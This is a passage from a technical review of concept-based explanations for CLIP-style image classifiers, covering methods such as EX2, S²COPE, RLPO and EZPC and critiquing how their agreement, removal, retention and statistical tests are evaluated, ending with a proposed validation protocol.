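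The length of the list and the length of an explanation are separate choices. A list of 80 concepts can give readable explanations if each explanation shows the five or ten largest contributions and a final line for the sum of the rest. A short list also makes it more practical to name concepts carefully, but the names still need checking. An automated agent called one of AnyBottle's concepts a fuel nozzle, although several of the images probably showed chainsaw handles.

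Deleting an important concept and repeating the selection, as with SpLiCE, shows whether other concepts can replace it. If "sled" replaces "snow" and agreement with the classifier stays the same, the explanation should list the two as alternatives. If agreement falls and no other concepts in the pool can restore it, the deleted concept carries information they lack, so it is a good candidate for direct testing on the original classifier.

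## Using the model's preferences to steer a language model's descriptions

AnyBottle and the other selection methods choose from concepts that already exist, either as words on a list or as units of an autoencoder. Another approach has a language model write descriptions of each class, scores each description by its similarity to images of that class, and trains the language model to write more descriptions like those that score well. A "preference" here means a higher similarity score. The resulting descriptions may show associations that nobody would have thought to list.

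In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) introduced Extract and Explore (EX2), a method of this kind. They found that text with no information about a class often raises accuracy as much as a real description does, and concluded that CLIP-style models rely heavily on such text to represent concepts. Their results are good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence about which features of an image the models use.

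### How EX2 trains the language model

EX2 puts 25 questions about every class to Mistral-7B, a language model. Some are direct, such as "Describe a photo of a CLASS NAME", while others ask for a poem, a short story or a critique of a photograph. Each answer d earns a reward:

R(d) = (1/n) Σ τ cos(xᵢ, d) − β · KL

The first term is the average cosine similarity between the answer and n images of the class (256 in EX2), multiplied by a constant τ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's word probabilities have moved from their original values. Without this penalty, training could produce unreadable text that scores highly. The weight β changes during training so that all runs drift from normal language by a similar amount. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes high-reward answers more likely. The CLIP-style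 model stays fixed throughout.

The reward does not account for how similar a description is to pictures of other classes. Suppose that "a flower in a garden" has a similarity of 0.30 to pictures of lilies and to pictures of roses, while "six pointed petals" has 0.28 for lilies and 0.22 for roses. EX2 gives the first description the higher reward for the class "lily", although only the second helps tell the two flowers apart.

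Esfandiarpoor and colleagues applied EX2 to seven models (CLIP, ALIGN, EVA, SigLIP, MetaCLIP, CLIPA and DFN) and six datasets (flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars). After training, they generated 25 descriptions per class and used them together as the class text. They kept a run for analysis only if these descriptions gave higher accuracy than the 80 generic templates of Radford and colleagues. Of the 42 runs, 33 passed, and seven of the nine failures involved the cars dataset or DFN. Among the runs that passed, the gains ranged from 0.1 points for MetaCLIP on birds, which could easily be chance, to 10.3 points for CLIP on flowers.

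### Spurious and non-visual descriptions

ChatGPT sorted the descriptions. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues call a description spurious if it gives no information about the class beyond its name, as in "Click to enlarge photo of CONCEPT". An informative description is non-visual if it does not describe the object's appearance, for example that the bobolink is a North American bird.

In 10 of the 33 runs, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative. For the other 23, the researchers classified the images once with only the spurious descriptions and once with only the informative ones. The spurious descriptions beat the templates by a considerable margin in 16 runs. Together with the first 10, that makes 26 of the 33 runs in which spurious text drove or considerably helped accuracy. The informative descriptions beat the templates in 19. The table shows five of these runs, with figures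 in percent.

| Images | Model | Informative share | 80 templates | All 25 descriptions | Spurious only | Informative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | CLIP | 55.3 | 63.3 | 73.7 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| Birds | CLIP | 83.5 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| Pets | MetaCLIP | 32.2 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Dogs | EVA | 36.6 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| Aircraft | ALIGN | 65.6 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 18.1 |

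The researchers then examined the 19 runs in which informative descriptions had helped. In four of them, fewer than a quarter of these descriptions mentioned anything visual. In 11 of the other 15, non-visual descriptions alone gave a considerable gain. Non-visual facts therefore dominated or contributed in 15 of the 19 runs. In the 15 direct comparisons, non-visual descriptions were more accurate than visual ones by over a point in seven cases, and visual descriptions were more accurate by that margin in four.

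Some of the text is barely a description. For EVA, the language model learned to repeat the word "dahlia", and for DFN it produced numbered captions such as "Canada Warbler Photo 1". For SigLIP, the language model's answers about Chihuahuas began with the breed's size and ears and ended as stories about a pet called Huey who had died.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suspected that SigLIP's preference for this kind of text came from its training data, which includes text that software extracted from images. As a preliminary test, they added "Click to enlarge" to the prompt "A photo of a [class name]". On the dog images, SigLIP's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.2%, while CLIP's fell from 58.5% to 58.3%. The effect is small but easier to interpret than the main results because only one phrase changed.

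### The class name does most of the work

Most EX2 descriptions, including the spurious ones, contain the class name. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the name contributes in a similar setting. They used GPT-3 descriptions like those whose accuracy Roth and colleagues had matched using random words. On ImageNet, accuracy was 55.3% with the class name alone, 59.5% with the name and descriptions, and 15.5% with descriptions alone. When they used labelled images to choose five descriptions per class from the same pool, accuracy without names rose to 19.4%.

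*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) found a larger benefit from using images to choose the descriptions. Without class names, descriptions chosen by a language model scored 3.2% on flowers, compared with 51.5% for descriptions chosen by their CLIP similarity to some training images. CLIP contributed to the second score by first using the class names to narrow each picture down to three candidates. But guessing among three would be right at most a third of the time, so the chosen descriptions did carry information about the images.

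Both results support EX2's premise that feedback from images improves descriptions. They also suggest that EX2 mostly compared different wordings of a class name. Deleting the class names from its descriptions and reclassifying the images would show how much the rest of the text contributes.

A few added words can also help by clarifying the class name. One of the flower classes is "thorn apple", which a text encoder might place near fruit. Adding a plant family or "native to Europe" moves the embedding towards plants, even if the added words describe nothing visible in the image. The generic templates never mention flowers, so some of CLIP's 10-point gain may come from clearer names. A fairer baseline would add "a type of flower" to every name.

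The baseline has another weakness. On the dog images, SigLIP scored 77.2% with the single prompt "A photo of a" plus the name and 76.8% with all 80 templates, so a prompt can beat the templates without capturing anything about dogs.

### Unequal groups

Averaging over more texts tends to raise accuracy, and the groups that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues compared differ in size. For CLIP on flowers, there were about nine non-visual descriptions per class but only five visual ones, and the non-visual group was more accurate (73.5% to 66.9%). The larger group was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons of visual with non-visual text, and in 18 of the 23 comparisons of spurious with informative text.

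The larger group may win because it averages over more texts, or training may have produced more of whatever the model scores highly. Comparing equal numbers of descriptions per class would help separate these explanations. Without that comparison, the results can't establish that CLIP relies more on habitat than on petals.

### From a preferred phrase to a visual feature

Even in a fair comparison, a description's success shows only that the text encoder places the phrase, together with the class name, near images of the class. It doesn't show which part of an image produced the similarity, or that the same association affects predictions made with the usual prompt. To investigate these questions, an analyst needs the contributions to an individual image's score, or an experiment that changes the image.

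The label "non-visual" adds to the difficulty because it refers only to the object. ChatGPT labels a description that places a bird in wetlands as non-visual, but the photographs may well show reeds and water. The phrase could then match a spurious cue in the background, or it could work only through the text encoder, as with the thorn apple. EX2's accuracy figures would look the same in both cases.

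Swapping one detail at a time gives more specific evidence. An analyst could change "North American" to "South Asian" in the bobolink description and count how many predictions change. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports similar tests with deliberately wrong descriptions, such as "a bird with blue wheels", and concludes that CLIP prioritizes the overall label over the details. If a swap does change predictions, the analyst can then compare photographs with and without the suspected background. EX2 is useful here as a source of hypotheses, which is how Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also recommend using it.

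### Differences between CLIP and ALIGN

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues read 50 random descriptions for each of two models, CLIP and ALIGN, on the flower and bird datasets to see which attributes they mentioned. For flowers, CLIP's descriptions more often mentioned the plant's family and size, while ALIGN's more often mentioned its parts and colour. The researchers then had each model classify the images using its own descriptions and the other model's. The table gives accuracy in percent.

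| Images | Classifier | 80 templates | Own descriptions | Other model's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | CLIP | 63.3 | 73.7 | 69.8 |
| Flowers | ALIGN | 59.4 | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| Birds | CLIP | 51.5 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| Birds | ALIGN | 36.8 | 39.7 | 37.5 |

Each model did best with its own descriptions. On the flowers, more than half of the gain over the templates transferred to the other model, which means that much of the wording learned in training was generally useful. On the birds, most of the gain was specific to one model.

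These differences could also come from the training runs. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and random starting point, so two runs with CLIP might also produce different attributes. Comparing the descriptions from two CLIP runs would show how much of the difference between CLIP and ALIGN comes from the models rather than the training runs.

### The penalty, the language model and the judge

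Esfandiarpoor and colleagues urge caution because reinforcement learning is unstable, and their results changed when they repeated the flower and bird runs with a weaker penalty, which allowed about twice as much drift from normal language. The share of informative descriptions fell in 10 of the 14 runs and rose in the other four. For MetaCLIP on birds, it dropped from 26.6% to 0.2%. For CLIP, it fell from 55% to 44% on flowers but rose from 84% to 90% on birds. The researchers see the overall decline as further evidence for the role of spurious text. A figure such as "45% spurious" therefore depends on the penalty setting as well as the model.

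The results also depend on the language model. Training can only favour text that the language model produces, so a visual feature that never appears in that text can't show up as a preference. In early experiments, another language model, Llama2-7B, failed to learn any helpful features. A description can also score highly without being true. One description that counts as visual is of a winter wren "covered with brown and grey eyes".

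ChatGPT agreed with the researchers on whether a description was informative in 86.3% of cases, and on whether it was visual in 88.1%. (The paper gives the sample size as 2,100 in one place and 500 in another.) That is good enough to tell EVA's lists of names from CLIP's descriptions of birds, but not to support fine distinctions. Two of the 10 runs classed as almost entirely spurious had about 23% informative descriptions, just under the 25% limit, and MetaCLIP's bird run was just above it. A few errors by ChatGPT could change how such runs are classed.

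### Newer encoders

Uninformative wording still affects newer encoders. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor to SigLIP, on ImageNet. With bare class names it scored 83.4%. Adding "itap of a", internet shorthand for "I took a picture", raised this to 84.5%, and averaging over eight prompts gave 85.1%. The average included prompts about origami and video games, which scored about 80% on their own. Changes in prompts and class names had similar effects on all five models in the study, including the original CLIP.

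The origami prompt was also the best one for the class "polecat", with 84% accuracy against 52% for the next best prompt. ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats, but only 32% of its polecat images have the right label, so the prompt probably matched whatever the mislabelled pictures show. An analyst who took the best-scoring prompt as an explanation would have concluded that the model associates polecats with origami.

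Volkov and colleagues tested short templates rather than generated descriptions, so their results don't show whether newer encoders also favour facts about habitat. In EX2, DFN was the most accurate model on all six datasets and gained the least from descriptions. Its descriptions beat the templates on only two datasets, by 0.5 and 1.4 points, and most of the descriptions were spurious. A model that already recognises the class name well may gain little from any description.

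### Scoring descriptions against other images

A later method fills the gap in EX2's reward. In *S²COPE* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and Mao have a language model that accepts images describe each picture several times. CLIP then scores every description t against its own picture v and all the other pictures v′ in a batch of 1,300:

R = log [exp(t · v / τ) / Σ exp(t · v′ / τ)]

The sum includes the picture itself, and τ is now a temperature that divides the similarities. With τ = 0.01 and two pictures, one of a lily and one of a rose, "a flower in a garden" from the earlier example scores log 0.5, or −0.69, because it fits both equally well. "Six pointed petals" scores almost 0, the maximum. The method pairs high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones and trains the language model to favour the higher-scoring one in each pair, without using class names or labels.

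When Xiang and colleagues removed the comparison with other pictures, the descriptions became generic and accuracy levelled off at a lower value. When they instead removed the reward for matching the picture itself, accuracy collapsed and the descriptions included background noise. The first result suggests that some of EX2's vague text may come from its reward rather than from the models it studied.

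The language model in S²COPE sees the pictures, so its descriptions reveal as much about the images as about CLIP, which can help in an audit. On a collection of skin photographs, it described "orange circular marker" and similar objects, which are coloured patches that appear beside benign lesions. The descriptions alone did not show that a classifier relied on these patches, so the researchers pasted one into images of malignant lesions that a linear classifier had classified correctly. The classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong. After the researchers removed the training images that the concepts had flagged and retrained the classifier, the figure fell to 59.9%.

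### Generating concept images

Some visual patterns are easier to show than to describe, so in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) train an image generator instead of a language model. They presented the method, reinforcement learning-based preference optimization (RLPO), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

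RLPO relies on an existing measure called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Given a set of images that show a concept, such as stripes, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer of a network from those of random images. The direction v at right angles to the boundary stands for the concept. The TCAV score is the share of test images of a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along v raises the class's output. Normally a person has to guess the concept and collect the images. RLPO generates them as follows:

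1. A model that answers questions about images supplies about 20 seed prompts for the class, such as "stripes" or "mud".
2. A reinforcement learning agent picks one of the prompts.
3. The image generator Stable Diffusion produces a batch of images from it, which RLPO splits at random into two groups.
4. RLPO computes the TCAV score of each group.
5. If neither score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.7, RLPO adjusts the generator to favour the kind of images in the better group.
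6. The agent receives a reward based on the score, and the cycle repeats.

For GoogleNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the three main zebra concepts came from the seed prompts "stripes", "running" and "mud". But the images for "running" showed trees, and a separate model matched them to the background of zebra photographs. The seed prompt is therefore an unreliable name for the resulting concept, so a user has to look at the images.

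A high final TCAV score is weak evidence, because the method trains the generator until the score is high. The score also counts only how many images respond in the right direction, not how strongly. Deleting matching regions from the zebra photographs is a more independent check, and it ranked the three concepts in the same order as TCAV.

In a survey, laypeople failed to recognise the generated concepts as relevant in 92% of answers, and experts in 65%. For concepts cut out of the class's own images, the figures were 7% and 10%. Taparia and colleagues conclude that RLPO finds concepts people wouldn't think of. Irrelevant concepts would produce the same result, so the survey supports this conclusion only together with tests on the classifier.

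RLPO's main experiments covered GoogleNet, InceptionV3 and two transformer classifiers, ViT and Swin. Another experiment tested a small network that classified faces as blond or not blond. None of these is a CLIP-style model, and RLPO uses CLIP only in tools that compare images or locate concepts, so its results add nothing to EX2's findings about CLIP. RLPO also uses different feedback from EX2, rewarding an effect on the classifier's output rather than similarity between a text and images of a class.

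If RLPO were applied to zero-shot CLIP with the dot product z · t as the class score, a small step along v in the final embedding would change that score in proportion to v · t, which is the same for every image. The TCAV score would then always be 0 or 1, and could not rank concepts. An analyst could instead measure the effect from an earlier layer, where it varies between images. As in the husky example, the output should be the difference between two class scores.

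## Testing whether the selected concepts account for the predictions

Every method described so far produces a list of concepts, which can look sensible but describe the classifier badly. Several numerical checks can detect this. The one that takes the least computation needs only the predictions of two models, so it makes sense to run it first. If it fails, the results of the other checks will apply to the wrong classifier.

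### Agreement with the original model

Agreement is the share of images on which the explained version and the original model predict the same class. It differs from accuracy, since two classifiers that are each right on 40% of images may agree on nearly all images or on none.

Ozdemir and colleagues report both measures for EZPC, which rebuilds CLIP's class scores from learned concept directions. The accuracy column below combines their results for training classes and held-out classes, weighted 80 to 20.

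| Images | Accuracy lost compared with CLIP (points) | Agreement with CLIP (%) | Predictions that differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.7 | 92.9 | 7.1 |
| Birds (CUB) | 1.0 | 84.0 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 80.3 | 19.7 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 1.1 | 79.9 | 20.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4.7 | 72.4 | 27.6 |

On CIFAR-100, EZPC loses half a percentage point of accuracy but predicts a different class from the original classifier for one image in five. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on larger datasets to semantic ambiguity rather than to a failure of the concept model. Similar classes are probably easier to swap, but the user needs to know that wherever the predictions differ, the explanation describes EZPC's prediction and not the original classifier's.

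*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports an even larger difference between the two measures. Deleting one group of concepts from a trained model changed 30.6% of its predictions but lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 81.4% to 80.9%.

Other measures of similarity can look better than agreement but be less informative. On the birds, the rank correlation between EZPC's and CLIP's class scores was 0.994, although 16% of the predictions differed. Most of that correlation comes from the order of classes that scored too low for either model to predict. Ozdemir and colleagues also report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.0001 between the two models' class probabilities on every dataset. The value may be this small only because of how they computed it, since their training formula applies softmax to the similarities without CLIP's multiplier of 100. Suppose CLIP scores "husky"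 0.01 higher than "wolf" and EZPC scores "wolf" 0.01 higher than "husky". The divergence is 0.00005 without the multiplier and 0.46 with it.

High agreement shows that the complete sum of contributions usually picks the original model's class, but not that the concepts have the right names. On the ImageNet subset, EZPC agreed with CLIP on 69.1% of images with 250 randomly chosen phrases, on 89.1% with 1,000 and on 92.9% with all 4,751, so most of the agreement comes from having enough directions. High agreement also doesn't show that the few concepts a user sees are enough to pick that class, because the 92.9% was measured using all 4,751 terms and EZPC's explanations display only ten.

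Making an explanation easier to understand can also make its output match the classifier's less often. *UFO* (2023) found this for a scene classifier, and also found that the concepts in the explanations depended heavily on which objective the researchers optimised.

### Removing the top concepts

A removal test deletes the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. In Ozdemir and colleagues' test of EZPC, removing the top concept changed 5.9% of predictions, removing the top three changed 9.9%, and removing the top ten changed 16.9%. Removing ten random concepts changed 1.4%.

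The test is partly circular, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a class score is the sum of five contributions:

0.08 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.20

Deleting the two largest terms lowers the score by 0.14, while deleting two random terms lowers it by 0.08 on average. No other pair can lower it as much, whatever the terms stand for. Ozdemir and colleagues report that removing ten concepts lowered the score by 0.226 on average. That figure is therefore the average sum of the ten largest terms, and it would be the same if those terms had meaningless names.

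The number of changed predictions is more informative, because a deleted concept can also count towards other classes. The published formula shows the subtraction for one class only, but lowering a single class's score by 0.23 would overturn almost any lead, so the same concepts were presumably deleted for the other classes too. Even so, deleting random concepts is a weak control. On average, 490 of the 4,751 concepts contribute more than 0.01 to an image's score, so ten random concepts include about one that does. In the median image, only 190 concepts do, so ten random concepts usually include none. A fairer control would draw the random concepts from those that pass this threshold.

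To test CLIP itself, the change has to go back through CLIP. If a is a concept direction of length 1 and z is the image embedding, the analyst can compute

z′ = z − (z · a)a

and compare z′ with CLIP's own class texts. For two classes with text embeddings h and w, the removal reduces the lead of h over w by

(z · a)(a · (h − w))

This number may not be large for the concept EZPC ranks first, so the test can fail. To remove several overlapping concepts, the analyst has to project out the whole subspace they span, because subtracting them one at a time brings back parts of the earlier ones. The control should remove the same number of other concept directions. If removing the top concepts changes many more predictions than the control does, CLIP's choices depend on the top concepts' directions, although the names given to those directions could still be wrong.

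### Why most predictions survive

Removing EZPC's ten largest contributions left 83.1% of its predictions unchanged. One reason is that many of its concepts are near-synonyms. For a picture of a pickup truck, the top ten include "cars", "car", "a vehicle", "passenger cars", "motor vehicle" and "motorized vehicle". All ten contributions lie between 0.026 and 0.031, so the next few are probably almost as large. With hundreds of active concepts, the rest can easily compensate for the ten removed.

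Another reason is that a concept can raise the winning class's score without helping it win, as fur did in the earlier husky example. In this variation, fur supplies three quarters of the husky score.

| | Husky | Wolf | Husky's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Snow | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Total without fur | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| Total without snow | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

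Fur ranks highest by contribution to the predicted class, husky, but removing it increases husky's lead over the runner-up, while removing snow changes the prediction to "wolf". Ranking concepts by their contribution to that lead instead puts snow above fur, which is the right order for this test.

A ranking shows which terms are largest, but for most images the prediction doesn't depend on the top ten. This counts against Ozdemir and colleagues' argument that rankings are sufficient for causal attribution even though so many concepts are active. An analyst can find out which concepts the prediction depends on by removing whole groups, such as every word for a vehicle, or by searching for the smallest set that changes the prediction, as Canizales and colleagues do. It is also useful to report how many concepts must be removed before half of the predictions change.

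### Keeping only the top concepts

A retention test instead deletes everything except the top concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports both tests for its model, MM-CBM, which adds one trained concept layer to CLIP's image encoder and another to its text encoder. For each concept, MM-CBM multiplies the image's activation by the class text's activation, and the five largest products make up the class score. The table gives MM-CBM's percentage accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The complete model scores 81.7%.

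| Number of concepts | Keep the top ones | Keep random ones | Remove the top ones | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4 | 18.3 | 59.9 | 74.5 |
| 2 | 70.7 | 36.2 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 54.9 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 76.4 | 3.9 | 22.1 |

MM-CBM's random control is much stronger than EZPC's because it draws only from concepts that contribute positively to the prediction, about ten per image. Three random picks from ten include an average of 0.9 concepts from the top three, while ten random picks from EZPC's 4,751 include an average of 0.02 from the top ten. A large gap is therefore harder to achieve for MM-CBM, so its 79.2% with the top three concepts against 54.9% with three random ones is more meaningful than EZPC's 16.9% against 1.4%. The results for birds were similar, with 72.6% for the top three and 57.2% for three random concepts.

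The last row is much weaker evidence. MM-CBM's score uses only five concepts, so keeping those five almost guarantees passing the test. Five random concepts come within about five points of the full accuracy.

Both tests also measure accuracy on the true labels. Counting how often the prediction stays the same would be better, because a removal that turns one wrong answer into another leaves accuracy unchanged.

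These results apply to MM-CBM, because it classifies images by adding up concepts, but not to zero-shot CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP scored 75.3% with the same encoders, so the two models must disagree on at least 6% of the images.

### Random lists, shuffled names and repeated runs

Each of these checks needs a comparison with a random concept list. In the same paper, the researchers retrained MM-CBM with shorter concept lists. With 500 concepts, a list ranked by the model's activations reached 69.3% on ImageNet and a random one reached 64.7%. With 2,000 the scores were 80.4% and 80.0%, and with 3,000 the random list scored higher. Random directions also did nearly as well as named concepts in the CIFAR-100 tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues. The random control therefore has to be as long as the selected list, and the gap between their scores matters more than either score alone.

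Swapping the names of two concepts doesn't change any class score, as with EZPC's directions, so tests of agreement, removal and retention can't show whether the names are correct. A test of the names has to use them, for example to look up which images show each concept.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes such a test, in which the researchers raised the activations of the concepts that an object detector had marked as present in each image by a fixed amount. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the birds. When they shuffled which detector label went with which model concept, accuracy was 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the birds. They conclude that the benefit depends on the names matching the concepts.

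The way the images were labelled may undermine this conclusion. For the training images, the researchers used the detector to check only for concepts on the list for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the labels partly reveal the true class, and raising those activations would help even if the concept names were only roughly right. The researchers' own diagnostic shows how much the lists reveal: deleting every concept that was not on the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. A better test would check every image for the same concepts.

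In a blind audit, GPT-4o compared the images that most activated each of 60 bird concepts with randomly chosen images, without knowing which group was which. It judged that the concept's name fitted 66.7% of the top images and 30.8% of the random ones. The names are therefore informative, but they didn't fit a third of the top images.

The last control is a second training run, because an autoencoder can find different units each time it is trained. Concept lists written by a language model also vary. When one was generated five times for CIFAR-100, pairs of versions shared an average of 48% of their combined concepts, counting close paraphrases as matches.

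### Whether a concept matters given the others

Removal tests measure the size of an effect but not how easily it could arise by chance. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proposes three statistical tests that work on the original classifier's outputs, so they don't require training a bottleneck. The global test checks whether the class score is related to a concept's activation across many images. The global conditional test checks whether the two are still related once the other concepts are known. For instance, "stick" may go with a high score for "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known. The local test checks whether the concept matters for a single image.

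The tests take the form of a betting game. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains the general idea. Someone who claims that a probability distribution is correct should be willing to sell bets at the prices it implies, and a challenger who makes a lot of money has evidence against the claim. Here the claim is that the concept doesn't matter. The challenger starts with a wealth of 1, and each round changes it to

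new wealth = old wealth × (1 + v × κ)

where v is the fraction staked and κ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. For the conditional test, each round takes an image's class score and its concept activations. It then replaces the activation of the concept in question with a random value that would be typical given the other activations. The bet pays off if the real combination looks more like earlier real ones than the altered combination does. If the concept adds nothing, the two are indistinguishable and the expected payoff is zero. The chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is then at most 1/20, so a challenger who gets there can reject the claim at the 5% level.

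The number of rounds also gives a ranking. If every bet staked half the wealth and paid 0.4 per unit staked, the wealth would grow by 20% per round and pass the threshold of 20 after 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1, it would take 62 rounds. Real bets sometimes lose, but the wealth still tends to reach the threshold sooner when the relationship is stronger.

Testing many concepts requires a stricter threshold, because 20 tests at the 5% level would produce up to one false finding on average if no concept mattered. Teneggi and Sulam require a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400 for the first of 20 concepts, 200 for the second, 133 for the third and so on. This keeps the expected share of false findings at 5% or less.

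The method was tested first on artificial numerical data and then on a network that counts coloured digits. In both cases, it was known which quantities were related. The conditional test kept false positives within the limit, but a simpler version with a linear measure of similarity found almost no relationships. With only 100 images, the working version ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant one. A negative result may therefore mean only that the test was too weak.

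The experiments on photographs covered zero-shot classification with eight image-text models, including three versions of CLIP. Each of ten animal classes had twenty candidate attributes, ten that the animal has and ten that it lacks, and the F1 score measured how many of the ten top-ranked attributes the animal has. The score was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a retrained bottleneck. Picking ten attributes at random would give 0.50, so the conditional test did only slightly better than chance. The score is also a poor measure of success, because a classifier can rely on attributes that an animal lacks, for example by using the absence of stripes to rule out a zebra.

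The local test did much better on the birds, with an F1 of 0.93, but part of this probably comes from the test's design. The attributes present in each image were the seven most typical of its species. For each attribute, the test compared the model's scores with and without restricting the birds to those that had it. Restricting to birds with a typical attribute increases the proportion from the right species, which raises the scores whether or not the model uses the attribute. The test also held only one to four other attributes fixed.

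Results on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes show why a concept's importance to a whole class (global) and to a single image (local) need separate tests. "Fishing" may not matter for the English springer class as a whole, but it mattered for a picture of a springer in water. The concepts came from SpLiCE, and a high SpLiCE weight did not guarantee that a concept passed the test.

A pass means that the concept and the class score are statistically related, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. Teneggi and Sulam point out that a concept direction can be at right angles to a class vector and still be related to the class score. If huskies usually appear in snow, the "snow" activation and the husky score rise together even if snow contributes nothing to the score. Conditioning on the other concepts helps only if the list includes whatever the classifier uses. If it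 relies on sleds and "sled" is not on the list, "snow" may pass instead. Duplicates can make concepts fail even if the classifier uses them, because "snow" and "snowfield" can each add nothing once the other is known. An analyst should therefore merge synonyms before testing.

To handle correlated concepts, *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and the true outcome, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. It also reports the share that nothing on the concept list explains, so the analyst can tell when the list is inadequate.

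One test of ICON used skin-cancer classifiers and added an artificial microscope-lens mark to some of the images. For classifiers trained without the mark, which could not have learned to rely on it, ICON gave the mark less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, even when it was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images. A linear probe gave it up to 12%. For classifiers trained with the mark, ICON's figure for the output layer rose to 43% as the mark became more common among the melanoma images. These classifiers were convolutional networks, so a test of this kind still has to be run on CLIP. ICON also requires concept labels, and it measures a share of variance, which is not the same as influence on the prediction, as CSM's variance filter showed.

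### Transplanting concept values

Another test moves the concept values of one image into another and checks whether the prediction moves with them. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, ran it on a deepfake detector with the Xception architecture, which classifies faces as real or fake and is not a CLIP-style model. They learned 16 concepts from one of its inner layers, using a method that *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) had applied to five ordinary image classifiers. They then split each image's activations into a neutral base and a set of concept values, and combined the base of one image with the values of another:

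new activations = base of image A + concept values of image B

When the rest of the detector processed the result, its prediction matched the one for image B in 87.3% of cases. The original network produces the final prediction, so this test avoids the circularity of subtracting terms from a rebuilt score.

But the 87.3% needs a baseline. About 78% of the test images were fake, so if the researchers drew the pairs at random and the detector was mostly right, A and B would have the same prediction about 66% of the time before any transplant. Pairs with different predictions would make a clearer test. Also, only about 25 directions account for most of the layer's variation, so transplanting 16 of them moves much of the representation, whatever the concepts mean. Transplanting 16 random directions would show how much of the effect comes from the selection.

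Vanian and colleagues also corrected 99.8% of misclassified images by adding or removing selected concepts. With only two classes, any change that moves an image far enough from the wrong class puts it in the correct one, so this result is weaker evidence than the transplant.

The same test would work on zero-shot CLIP with SpLiCE, which splits an embedding into a sum of words and a leftover part. An analyst could add the leftover from a husky picture to the words from a wolf picture and classify the result with CLIP's class texts. If the prediction is still "husky", it came from the leftover, so the words do not explain it.

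### A compact protocol

The following steps use images that played no part in selecting or training the concepts:

1. Measure agreement with the original model on at least 1,000 images. At 93% agreement, that number gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Set aside the images on which the predictions differ.
2. Measure agreement again using only the concepts that the user will see.
3. Rank concepts by their contribution to the lead over the runner-up. Remove the top one, three, five and ten from the image embedding, and classify the result with the original model. Then keep only those concepts and repeat.
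4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with random lists of the same length, and draw the random concepts for step 3 from the active ones.
5. Check the names against labelled images, with shuffled names as the control.
6. Train or select the concepts at least twice more, and drop any that are important in only one run.
7. For the few concepts on which a conclusion depends, merge synonyms and run a conditional test with a correction for the number of concepts.
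8. Transplant concept values between images with different predictions, using random directions as the control.

The report should state the exact model and class texts, the number of images, the length of the concept list and how the random concepts were drawn. It should show each result next to its random control. For an individual explanation, users also need to see the runner-up class and how much of the score comes from concepts not shown.

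## Testing explanations with interventions, known biases and human judges

Researchers can also check an explanation against something outside it. They can use it to predict what an edit will do and then make the edit, see whether it reveals a bias they already know about, or have people use it in a task.

### Removing "glasses" from pictures of faces

If "glasses" in a SpLiCE decomposition stands for glasses, deleting the word should make a classifier worse at detecting glasses without affecting its other abilities. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by classifying whether the person wears glasses and the person's gender. They decomposed each image into words, set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, and classified the rebuilt embedding with CLIP's class texts. They also trained a linear probe on the word weights and removed the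 same concept from it.

| Classifier | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, rebuilt by SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| The same without "glasses" | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Probe on SpLiCE weights | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| The same without "glasses" | 0.85 | 0.59 |

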